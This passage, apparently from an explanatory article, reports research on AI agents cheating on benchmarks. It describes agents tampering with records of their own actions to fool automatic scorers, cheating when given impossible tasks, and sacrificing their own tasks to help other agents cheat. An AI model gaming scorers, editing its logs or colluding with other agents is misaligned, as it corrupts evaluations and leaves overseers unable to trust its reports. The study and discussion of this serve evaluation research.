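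Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had accidentally received impossible tasks. If a benchmark gives no credit for reporting that a task can't be done, cheating raises an agent's expected score for the same reason that guessing does on tests that give no credit for abstaining.

At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful alterations, all small. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and showed no sign of trying to deceive people. But the same tampering would also fool an orchestrator that judges a partner by its activity log, so the orchestrator needs evidence from a source the partner can't edit.

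One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which made almost no mistakes in Chu and Huang's benchmark, so a model that knows when to check a partner can evidently still cheat on its own task. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help others cheat, which doesn't fit the idea that each agent simply maximizes its own score.

Wijk and colleagues describe what the agents did, but not which reward component, if any, led to it. Their investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehavior. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without a suspected component and compare how often each version cheats.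 Only the developer can run that experiment for models like these.
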